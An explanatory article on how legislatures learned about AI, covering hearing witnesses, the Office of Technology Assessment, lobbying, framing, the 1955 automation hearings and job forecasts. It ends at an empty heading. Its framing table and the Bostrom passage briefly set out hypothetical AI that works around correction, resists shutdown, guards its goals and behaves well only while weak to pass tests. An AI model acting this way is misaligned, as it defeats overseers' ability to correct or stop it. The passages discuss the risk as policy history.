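# How legislators first learned about artificial intelligence and who shaped their view of it

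## How legislatures learn about a technical subject

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as reading, planning or recognising a face. Elected legislatures have been hearing about it since the 1950s, at first as "automation". Few legislators have technical training, so most of what they know about AI came from company executives, officials, academics, consultants, campaigners, journalists and their own staff. Some of these informants spoke of jobs and growth, some of foreign competitors, some of unfair decisions, and a few of machines that their makers might be unable to stop. Who reached legislators first matters to a later political dispute over whether early informants turned attention toward jobs and productivity and away from the danger of losing control of AI.

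### Staff, hearings, papers and visitors

A member usually first hears of a new technology from the press or from staff. The aide who handles technology tends to cover several other subjects too, and may have only an hour or two to turn a newspaper story into advice. Committees are slower and more formal. Witnesses give them oral evidence (testimony, in American usage), and people and organisations submit written evidence to their inquiries. Legislative support agencies, which the legislature funds to provide research and advice, write briefings and answer members' questions. Lobbyists visit and bring their own research, and some offices have policy fellows, who are specialists paid by an outside body. A consultancy's forecast of AI's effect on output or jobs can reach members by several of these routes at once. For example, a newspaper prints the figure, a witness repeats it and an aide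 copies it into a speech.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) drew on earlier surveys of legislators to describe an overabundance of information that leaves them unsure what to trust. Legislators could check some of what they are told about AI by using it themselves, but their use remains limited. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices had chatbots but no authorisation for the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. Critics cited in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) said that politicians who do not use AI cannot grasp how fast it is changing.

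### Who chooses the witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, describes how congressional committees choose witnesses for hearings. Members and staff propose names, and the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which of them to invite. Since 1970, the rules have let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A committee may want a range of opinions or one in particular.

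A British select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that examines a subject or a government department. It opens an inquiry with a public call for written evidence, to which anyone may reply. The committee's clerks, permanent officials with no party role, suggest witnesses, often from among those who wrote in, and the members settle the list together. Many committees also appoint a specialist adviser, typically an academic, who proposes names and questions. The records of a British inquiry therefore let historians compare the people who volunteered their views with the much smaller group the committee chose to question, more fully than congressional records do.

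Ban and colleagues gathered 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses by the organisation each belonged to. Among witnesses with a known affiliation, 25% were executive branch officials, about 9% came from corporations, 6.5% from trade associations, 8.5% from think tanks and universities combined, and 2.3% from labour unions. Using House transcripts from 1997 onward, they also measured the share of each witness's words that belonged to an analytical vocabulary. Officials and researchers scored highest and private citizens close to the bottom, though the gap between officials and citizens was only about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. This method doesn't measure whether the analysis was good or whose interest it served.

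Their finding about timing matters more for AI. When a hearing has a bill attached, committees bring in more unions, trade associations and membership groups, which speak for people the bill would affect. In exploratory hearings with no bill, officials, researchers and corporations make up a larger share of the witnesses. First hearings on a new technology are usually exploratory, so they are likely to include companies and professors but few unions. A business-heavy list of early AI witnesses is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate effort to steer Congress.

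A chair who holds a hearing to explore a subject may already have a view of it. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, begins with a Senate hearing early in the coronavirus outbreak. The chair, Lamar Alexander, called four witnesses to explain what the virus might do, and said at the same hearing that "most people in the United States are at low risk".

### The Office of Technology Assessment and what remained

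In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical subjects for more than two decades. The agency grew out of a complaint that Senator Edward Bartlett made in 1963. He objected that committees too often took their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. His speech appears in the Congressional Research Service's history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

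The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was responsible for telling Congress early about the good and bad effects of new technology. Its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, and the director, who had no vote. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a study. Staff and outside contractors produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out policy options without recommending one. The OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995.

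Critics mainly complained that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow, biased and redundant. Full studies could take 18 months or more, so some arrived after Congress had already decided. Republicans accused the agency of bias, above all in its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence plan, while its defenders replied that it had judged that the technology would not work. The charge of redundancy mattered most in 1995. A new Republican majority in the House had promised smaller government, and Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, argued that other agencies could do the same studies. A proposal to move most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed. Congress ended the funding but never repealed the law that created OTA, so the agency still legally exists.

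Ban and colleagues compared two House committees that had relied heavily on OTA (the science committee and Energy and Commerce) with committees that had made little use of it. After OTA closed, the heavy users called fewer outside experts, rather than more to make up for the loss. Researchers had made up 7.3% of witnesses before 1995, and the closure was associated with a drop of at least 24% in their invitations, which lasted into the following Congresses. Ban and colleagues suggest that this happened because OTA's staff had helped committees find scientists and sort through their competing claims. However, the affected group includes only two committees, and Congress cut committee staff in the same year, so the loss of OTA may not account for the whole drop.

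Two agencies took over parts of the work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' requests and writes background reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal programmes, ran a trial technology assessment in 2002, on biometrics at the border. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO had completed 16 assessments by 2019. That year it opened a dedicated science and technology office with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. During the AI boom of the 2010s, Congress thus had a research service and an audit office that produced about one technology assessment a year.

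Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with outside donations, and Parliament later took it over and made it permanent. It has a small staff and is best known for briefings of about four pages. These suit busy members better than a long assessment, but leave less room to explain an unfamiliar argument.

American arrangements were still unsettled in late 2026. GAO asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027 and listed the effects of emerging technology among its five priorities. Roll Call reported that a House committee had approved $611.9 million, a quarter less than the year before. In October 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks,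 which clearly responds to the old complaint about speed. The bill specified no funding, and similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses.

### Lobbying as research help

When a legislature does little research of its own, outsiders can supply it. Older theories treat lobbying either as exchange, in which groups buy votes with money or favours, or as persuasion, in which groups change legislators' minds with information. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed a third account, in which lobbyists pick legislators who already share their aims and give them policy information, political intelligence and labour. They compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only to a legislator who also puts in effort.

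Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours a month for two subjects it cares about equally, retraining for displaced workers and the safety of advanced AI. Each policy memo takes ten hours, so the office writes two on each subject. Then a trade association offers to do half the work on every retraining memo. Each one now takes the office five hours, so in the same 40 hours it can write four memos on retraining and two on safety. Retraining now accounts for two-thirds of the office's memos, even though the legislator's opinions have not changed.

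If lobbying mostly works this way, legislators could lose sight of control risk without anyone arguing against it, just because many groups offered help on jobs and competitiveness and hardly any offered help on control. This influence would also be hard to detect, since legislators who received help would go on saying what they already believed.

Lobbyists' help can extend to drafting legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes lobbyists for AI companies offering draft bills around Congress. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Federation supports the bill to rebuild OTA and has an interest in making Congress look short of expertise, but a ready-made draft is the kind of legislative labour that Hall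 and Deardorff had in mind.

### An experiment on briefings

It is hard to tell from observation alone whether information changes what legislators do, because those who seek out a briefing may already favour the bill. To avoid this problem, Zelizer ran an experiment while working as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a cross-party group in an American state legislature that the dissertation does not name. The study covered 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. Zelizer briefed each legislator one to one on four randomly chosen bills, with a short research report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Every legislator accepted a meeting.

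The main measure was cosponsorship, which means publicly signing on to support a bill. Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5% of those on which they had one. After adjustment for differences among bills and legislators, the gap was 5.0 percentage points, an increase of about 60% over the rate without a briefing. A later replication, which Zelizer pooled with the first study, suggested that legislators who had no briefing themselves but shared an office with a briefed colleague responded nearly 80% as strongly.

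The briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. Briefed legislators were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor that bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This result rests on a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, and the cosponsorship figure is statistically weak, but it suggests that research can lower support as well as raise it.

The briefing had more effect on legislators who were more sympathetic to a bill's sponsor. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) estimated this sympathy from how often each legislator had backed the sponsor's other bills. At low levels of sympathy, the briefing made little difference. At the average level, it raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, and the gap was wider at higher levels. Zelizer concluded that information had polarised the chamber because it helped legislators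 act on leanings they already had. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that help works on allies.

The setting probably favoured a large effect. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on the subject, so legislators had few other sources of information. Legislators learning about AI have heard from many more sources. The experiment also measured support for existing bills, so it could not show whether a briefing changes which problems a legislator takes up. Later studies have tested messages about AI itself.

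### One system, four descriptions

The problem a legislator sees in an issue depends partly on how the issue is framed. A frame is a way of describing an issue that picks out one problem, and so one kind of remedy, from several possible ones. For example, an AI system might read insurance claims, decide them and pay the money with no clerk involved. A witness could truthfully describe this system in any of the ways below. The committees are those of the US House of Representatives, and their pairings with the descriptions are only illustrative, since chairs compete for subjects.

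| Frame | What the witness stresses | Likely committee | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity tool | It does the work of 200 clerks | Education and Workforce | Retraining, help for firms that adopt it |
| National advantage | Foreign rivals are building better ones | Armed Services or Science | Research money, export controls |
| Source of bias | It rejects more claims from some groups | Judiciary | Audits, rights of appeal |
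| Control problem | It meets its targets in ways nobody intended, and works around attempts to correct it | No settled home; perhaps Science | Tests before release, limits on what it may do, a reliable means of shutting it down |

Agenda-setting is the process that determines which questions get a legislature's attention. Here it decides which of the four hearings takes place, if any. The control frame starts at a disadvantage, whatever its merits, because no committee has a long-standing constituency for it, as labour committees do with workers and employers.

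Witnesses often answered questions about control by distinguishing narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small range of tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Control risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or stop it. This risk is not limited to AGI. The claims system in the example is narrow, and its owners could still lose control of it, though with far smaller consequences. Testimony that AGI is decades away therefore does not rule out control risk before then.

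By 2016 a committee clerk preparing an AI inquiry could easily have found the case that control risk could be catastrophic, and eminent people willing to explain it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that machines may come to exceed human intelligence, and that greater intelligence does not by itself bring humane goals, since almost any level of ability can serve almost any aim. Whatever its final aim, a capable system would have reason to avoid being switched off, to keep its goals unchanged and to acquire resources. Human values are hard to specify exactly, and a system might behave well only because it was still weak, so tests would reassure its makers until it was too late to correct it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make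 AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. The accompanying research agenda listed control alongside verification, security and the effects of AI on employment. The case for control risk was theoretical, and prominent researchers thought it premature. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

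### The limits of the hearing record

Studies of how legislators learn rely mostly on hearings because hearings leave transcripts. A private briefing, a telephone call or a memo from an aide leaves little trace. American lobbying disclosures list clients and subjects but not what the lobbyist said. A member who never mentions the risk of losing control of AI in public may not have heard of it, or may have heard of it privately and dismissed it.

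Members' remarks in session are partly performance. Ban and colleagues stress that committees use hearings to promote party agendas as well as to learn, and Park has built a score for how much political messaging a member's remarks contain. A member may ask about runaway machines out of real worry or to get news coverage. The question is better evidence of real inquiry if the member follows it up, the committee calls another witness on the point, or the answer appears in the committee's report.

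## Automation, Japan and the first briefings, 1955 to 1995

Congress first took evidence on automation in October 1955, at hearings that Representative Wright Patman of Texas chaired for a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report. The phrase "artificial intelligence" was about six weeks old and came from an August funding proposal by the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues. "Automation" was not yet in standard dictionaries, and the subcommittee used it loosely for everything from parts-handling machinery to computers. But its members understood that the new element was what engineers call feedback. Electronic sensors passed information back to an earlier stage of a process, which then corrected itself, for example when a tool wore down.

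Members of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report had encountered automation in the press before they held hearings on it. To explain the hearings, the committee cited the many popular magazines that had raised the question of whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse".

### The hearings of 1955

*Automation and Technological Change* (1955), a report of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, lists all 27 witnesses the subcommittee heard over nine days. Thirteen came from companies, among them Ford, General Electric and the Pennsylvania Railroad. Six were union leaders or officials, including Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO). The rest were three government officials, three scientists and engineers from universities and research institutions, a former chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and John Diebold, who ran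 a consultancy on automation.

Unions therefore supplied 22% of the witnesses, almost ten times their average share in the hearings that Ban and colleagues counted from 1960 onward. This is surprising because few union witnesses usually appear at hearings with no bill attached. Part of the explanation may be that the CIO had campaigned for the hearing. In April 1955 it held a conference on automation in Washington, mainly to build pressure for a congressional investigation, according to the Trotskyist magazine *Fourth International*. The CIO invited Diebold, the economist Walter Buckingham and Senator Joseph O'Mahoney to give papers, and no one spoke for industry. Diebold and Buckingham testified in October, and O'Mahoney sat on the subcommittee. But the Joint Committee had assigned the study in March, three weeks before the conference, so the unions did not start the inquiry.

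Reuther gave the gloomiest testimony. *Time*'s *Automation* quoted his example of an engine-block line where 41 workers did what had once taken 117, and his warning that without planning the country could drift into mass unemployment and depression. The best-known rebuttal came from Benjamin Fairless, chairman of US Steel, who told a Chamber of Commerce meeting the next day that such fears were "just plain silly". He pointed out that telephone companies had installed dial phones throughout the 1940s and still employed 79% more operators in 1950 than in 1940.

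At the hearings, the two sides were closer than these speeches suggest. No witness opposed automation. Unions wanted retraining, severance pay and help with moving, and expected a much shorter working week. Most industry witnesses thought hours would fall little in the near future because people would want new products more than leisure, and some predicted a labour shortage. The subcommittee endorsed neither forecast. It accepted that many workers would suffer, especially middle-aged ones whose skills had lost their value, and recommended that employers treat retraining as a cost of the new machines. It saw no need for major economic legislation.

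Its members were most disturbed by a shortage of engineers. Witnesses told them that the Soviet Union was graduating professional engineers at nearly twice the American rate, and technicians at 30 or 40 times that rate. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, said the Soviet Union was certainly training more scientists. Jobs and national competition, the two frames that dominated later debates on AI, were thus already in the first congressional report on automation.

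Congress had set the focus on jobs before any witness testified. The Employment Act of 1946 had created the Joint Committee to study employment, production and purchasing power. Before the hearings began, the subcommittee had settled on five questions: how many workers machines would displace, what would happen to purchasing power, who would get the gains in productivity, how the structure of business would change, and what would happen to investment. It touched on military uses only in passing. A witness who worried about machines that people could not stop would have been off the subject.

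### The automation commission

Unemployment kept Congress interested in automation. In July 1964 senators held a hearing on a proposal for a national commission, one of a long series of hearings that the U.S. Senate published as *Nation's Manpower Revolution*. The record includes letters from Diebold, from the head of the machinists' union, from the chairman of United Aircraft and from several academics. That August Congress passed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it. The commission's fourteen members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer company IBM, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow.

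The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), went to the president and Congress. Its main finding was that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work. The commission argued that total demand for goods and services sets the general level of unemployment, while technology helps determine who loses their jobs.

Suppose, for example, that output per hour rises 3% a year and the number of people wanting work rises 1.5%. If hours stay the same, the economy has to produce about 4.5% more each year to employ everyone. If spending grows by only 3%, unemployment rises, and it can look as if the machines are to blame. The commission recommended that the government use taxes and spending to keep demand growing. For people who would still be left behind despite growth, it proposed public service jobs, more free education and a minimum income.

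The commission seemed to be right. Unemployment fell from about 5.0% when Johnson signed the law to 3.8% when the report appeared, according to the blog *Conversable Economist* (2014). A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* argued more cynically that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" when the economy was already booming. The fall in unemployment is good evidence that strong demand could absorb the workers displaced by the machines of the 1960s, but weaker evidence about machines that could also do the new jobs. The commission did not expect such machines soon.

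### Norbert Wiener's two warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. His two warnings about automatic machines fared differently in Congress.

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, that automatic factories would soon cause disastrous unemployment, and offered to help the union prepare. Reuther replied with interest, and in 1955 he gave Congress much the same warning. He had plenty of other sources, including members who worked on the engine lines, so the letter may not have made much difference. But it is a plausible way for Wiener's fear about employment to have reached Congress.

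Wiener's other warning was about control. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared learning machines to the talisman in a horror story that grants wishes literally, with terrible results. He argued that a machine that makes its own decisions need not make the ones its owners would have made or would accept. He developed the point in the journal *Science* in 1960, arguing that machines can act faster than people can follow, so their operators may notice a problem too late to intervene. The operators would therefore have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they had given the machine was the one they really wanted. This argument is close to the modern account of control risk.

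Patman's subcommittee did not call Wiener, and its report mentions neither him nor this argument. The subcommittee came closest when it told industrialists who boast of "thinking machines" not to leave government and labour to deal with the resulting problems, by which it meant lost jobs. By the early 1960s writers on unemployment were using "cybernation", from Wiener's word cybernetics, for the combination of computers and automatic machinery.

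Industry can hardly be blamed for this. The companies that testified in 1955 did not need to steer members away from an argument that nobody was making to them. Wiener was famous and easy to find, but he was writing about machines that did not exist yet, while the car workers had already lost their jobs.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced two computer projects. One was to spend about $100 million building machines 100 to 1,000 times faster than the best American supercomputers. The other, the Fifth Generation project, was to spend about $500 million pursuing AI. Most computers then had a single processor that worked through data from memory more or less one step at a time. The Japanese planned to use many processors at once and to have them draw inferences from words, sentences and pictures as well as do arithmetic.

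Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to American readers in *The Fifth Generation* (1983). They argued that the nation that led in machines that could reason with expert knowledge would lead in much else, and that the United States had the ability to match Japan but lacked the will. In *Newsweek*, Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer laboratory, compared the threat to another Pearl Harbor.

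Congress was already interested. The *Congressional Record* shows that Representative George Brown introduced an Information Science and Technology Act in January 1983, with Don Fuqua, chairman of the House Committee on Science and Technology, as a cosponsor. In June two of that committee's subcommittees held hearings on *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures*. In November Fuqua opened hearings on supercomputers by saying that "Japan is threatening our entire computer industry", according to *Supercomputers*, in *Physics Today*.

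The main witness described in *Physics Today*, President Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth, disagreed. He told the committee that American companies were raising their own research spending and that government should not choose technologies for them. He ruled out a "crash" programme but wanted wider access to supercomputers for university researchers and more trained people, since American universities had awarded only 225 doctorates in computer science and engineering the year before.

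Feigenbaum later described less formal dealings with Congress in *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*, his notes on the papers he gave to Stanford. He recalled a period of "high level science politics" after the book appeared, when legislators became interested in how much the United States should invest relative to Japan and Europe. He sent a telegram supporting a position that Wesley Clark, a computer pioneer then working for Senator Kennedy, wanted to defend. Later in the decade he met Tom Campbell, a former Stanford professor who had entered the House, and gave him a white paper on technology policy. Campbell, he wrote, "listened very carefully to what we had to say". These contacts would not appear in a count of hearing witnesses, and they look much like the help to friendly legislators that Hall and Deardorff described.

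Feigenbaum had a stake in the answer. He had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, as a critical reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* pointed out at the time, and his laboratory depended on contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of AI. These ties do not make his argument wrong, but they are the kind of conflict of interest that Senator Bartlett had complained about twenty years earlier.

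Other computer scientists thought the threat was exaggerated. Jacob Schwartz of New York University judged the Japanese goals unrealistic, according to a 1983 article that rbielak reposted as *Blast from the past*. McCarthy, by then also at Stanford, complained in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that the project's stated aim, "knowledge information processing", was too vague to commit anyone to a particular result. The sceptics turned out to be closer to being right about AI. When the Japanese showed a machine in the United States in 1989, it impressed experts, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that it had advanced AI less than people had expected.

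The alarm still changed what Congress spent. For fiscal 1985 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, asked for $47 million to give scientists access to advanced computers. The White House budget office cut the request to $20 million, but Congress added $40 million, bringing the total to $60 million, ten times the previous year's figure. Most of the new money bought time on fast computers rather than research on AI. In 1984 Congress also passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which reduced the antitrust risk for competitors that do research together. Feigenbaum's reasoning machines had made the race more vivid, but members could support these measures without forming a view about AI.

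### Britain: a matter for ministers

British policy on AI swung more sharply than American policy in these years, and Parliament had little to do with it. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the public body that funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill divided it into three areas. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He was scathing about the third area, which was supposed to connect the other two, and especially about building general-purpose robots. He wrote that none of the field's discoveries had had the impact its researchers had promised.

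His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks for a plan by trying every possibility soon has too many to try. With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 possible sequences after two steps and 810,000 after four. Methods that worked in a toy world of a few blocks would therefore fail in the real world unless people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. The council cut back its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

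Lighthill had written his study for a funding body, and no parliamentary committee had asked for it. The best-known argument over his conclusions took place on BBC television, where McCarthy and Donald Michie of Edinburgh University opposed him. Lighthill did not discuss whether people could control advanced machines, and his conclusions made the question seem pointless because he thought such machines were not coming.

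Japan's announcement led Britain to reverse the policy within a decade. The Department of Industry set up a committee under John Alvey, a senior engineer at British Telecom, and in April 1983 ministers told the House of Commons that they would follow most of its advice. The Alvey programme was to spend £350 million over five years, with £200 million from public funds and the rest from industry. The money was for chips, software engineering, better ways for people to work with computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name for AI that Lighthill's criticism had not discredited. MPs could question the minister and vote on the department's budget as usual, but officials and industrialists had worked out the programme before it reached them.

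The European Community followed in early 1984 with ESPRIT, a five-year computing programme that *Physics Today* put at $1.25 billion. National ministers again made the decision, after asking the European Parliament for an opinion. Members of Congress had at least publicly questioned a presidential adviser about the Japanese challenge.

### The Office of Technology Assessment on AI

Congress also had its own advisers at OTA. The agency did no major assessment of AI as a whole in the 1980s, but it discussed AI in several broader studies. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*, OTA presented the Fifth Generation project in 1983 as part of a competitive challenge to the American computer industry. Its analysts thought that Japanese firms might use AI to overcome the American lead in software.

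*Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) returned to the questions of 1955. OTA expected little effect on total employment during the 1980s but serious trouble in some industrial regions, particularly around the Great Lakes, and set out options for training and education. *Information Technology R&D* (1985) included AI as one of four case studies, along with computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering, and dealt mainly with research money, trained people and foreign rivals. Although OTA had no product to sell or union to protect, it described AI mostly in terms of jobs and competition because the committee chairs who could request its studies were asking about them.

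Missile defence raised the question of human control in the 1980s. Reagan's plan required a system that could detect and shoot down Soviet missiles within minutes of launch, and DARPA was funding advanced computing partly for military uses of this kind. In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Keyworth and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, about who would give the order to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. Keyworth said that he had not. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if a mistake provoked a real Soviet attack. Cooper replied that technology might make it impossible for the president to make such a mistake, and Biden said this answer was a reason not to let Cooper run the programme.

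OTA studied a related danger in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988). Only a nuclear war could realistically test the software for a full missile defence. The agency concluded that there was a significant chance the software would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it.

The senators and OTA worried about error and haste, not about a machine with aims of its own. But they had reached part of Wiener's argument, that a system may act too fast for anyone to correct it and that its makers may not find a fault until it matters. They did so without prompting from AI researchers, because the system was a funded weapon with a possible target. Their concern was limited to missile defence, and once that programme shrank at the end of the Cold War, no committee had a reason to ask the same questions about AI in general.

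### The claim of a first hearing in 2016

In November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". In a press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, his office called it "Congress' first ever hearing focused solely on artificial intelligence". In his opening statement, Cruz left out "solely" and called it the first congressional hearing on AI. The Computing Research Association, which represents computer science departments and laboratories, was more cautious and reported only that Cruz "thought" it was the first. The committee's notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), could mean only that it was the first in that committee.

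The version with "solely" may well be true. The 1955 hearings were about automation, the 1983 hearings were about Japan and supercomputers, and the 1984 Senate session was about missile defence. The Online Books Page lists publications by subcommittees of the House science committee from about 1975 to 1986, and none of the titles begins with "Artificial intelligence". This is only partial support, because another committee could have held a hearing solely on artificial intelligence, or this one could have held it under a title such as "robotics" or "expert systems".

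Cruz's shorter version is misleading. House members were taking evidence on the Japanese computer challenge in 1983, 33 years before his hearing, and OTA gave Congress a case study of AI in 1985. OTA's staff could have pointed this out, but Congress had closed the agency in 1995.

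## How the forecasts of jobs and growth were made

When Senator Cruz held his hearing in November 2016, several estimates of AI's effect on jobs and growth were already circulating, and others soon followed. Legislators in Europe and the United States repeatedly heard the same few numbers: 47% of jobs, 9% of jobs, a doubled growth rate, $15.7 trillion and $13 trillion. A House of Commons Library briefing on AI, for example, linked to the studies behind the first three. Each number is an estimate of something narrower than the people citing it usually had in mind.

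### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how many American jobs computers could technically do. Osborne specialized in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples. Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. After merging some categories and dropping others that lacked data, they had 702 occupations covering 138 million jobs.

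Nobody had a list of which occupations AI could take over, so Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a short one by hand for "The Future of Employment". With a group of machine learning researchers, they read descriptions of occupations and labelled the 70 they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if it could not.

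They chose nine O*NET ratings of things they thought would be hard for computers. Three covered dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two covered originality and the fine arts, and four covered dealing with people, such as persuading or caring for them. To label the remaining occupations, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Their classifier could detect cases where one rating mattered only if another was high, which a simple weighted sum would miss. It gave each occupation a score f and converted it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%.

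Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 70% and low risk if it was below 30%. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, or about 65 million people. Medium-risk occupations employed 19% and low-risk occupations 33%. The 47% figure depends on the cut-off the researchers chose, because it includes every worker in an occupation just above 70% and none in an occupation just below it.

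The researchers trained the classifier on half of the 70 labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. They took this as a sign that small changes to the 70 would make little difference to the result. But the test compared the classifier only with the researchers' own judgements, so it could not show whether those judgements were right.

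Frey and Osborne acknowledged much of this in the paper, writing that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether a firm buys a machine. They also ignored cases in which a machine takes over part of a job and leaves the worker more time for the rest. Their timescale was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". In 2018 they defended the estimate as a measure of exposure to automation, not a prediction of mass unemployment. This defence is partly fair, but they had also called the 47% "jobs at risk" and written that computers were likely to replace most transport and office workers relatively soon, so readers had some reason to take the figure as a forecast.

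The number spread well before the paper reached a journal. The bank Citi published a follow-up report by Frey and Osborne, *Technology at Work*, in February 2015. The journal version of the paper, *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2016), appeared online on 29 September 2016, three years after the working paper.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) has so far been partly right about which work would be hard to automate. It predicted that machines would take over legal writing and clerical work early, and language models can now do a good deal of both. But it rated mathematicians as fairly safe because their job requires original ideas, and AI systems have since proved new theorems. Its two-decade forecast runs until 2033.

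### The OECD's 9%

The main reply came through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does research and gives policy advice for a group of mostly rich countries. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation and shop salespeople a 92% chance, but only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

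Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which adults report the tasks they do at work. They matched each American worker in the survey with Frey and Osborne's scores for that person's occupation, but because the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, each worker had several possible scores. The researchers gave these scores equal weight at first and estimated an equation linking them to the workers' tasks and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores that fitted the equation best, estimated it again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They used the final equation to predict a score for each worker in 21 countries and counted the workers who scored 70% or above.

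The answer was 9% for the United States and 9% on average across the 21 countries. Country figures ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues built their 9% estimate on Frey and Osborne's scores, so it is not independent of the 47% estimate, and any mistake in the original 70 labels could affect both. They also kept the 70% cut-off. The main change was that their scores bunched towards the middle, so many jobs that had been above the cut-off fell below it. Some of this bunching reflects real differences between workers in the same occupation, but some is probably a by-product of the method, because predictions from this kind of equation tend to vary less than the data behind them. A worker with a score of 65% is not much safer than one at 75%, but only the second counts towards the 9%. The equation also included gender, education and income,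 so two people who did exactly the same tasks could get different scores.

"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) warned that even its figure of 9% of jobs at high risk was not an estimate of jobs lost, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates demand for labour. It concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs but that less qualified workers would be hurt most. A 2018 OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk and that another 32% would change substantially.

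The difference between the 9% and 47% estimates mattered less to a legislator than it seemed, because both teams found that low-paid and less educated workers were the most exposed, and both proposed that workers learn new skills. The teams disagreed about the size of the problem, which everyone already described in terms of jobs.

### Accenture's doubled growth rate

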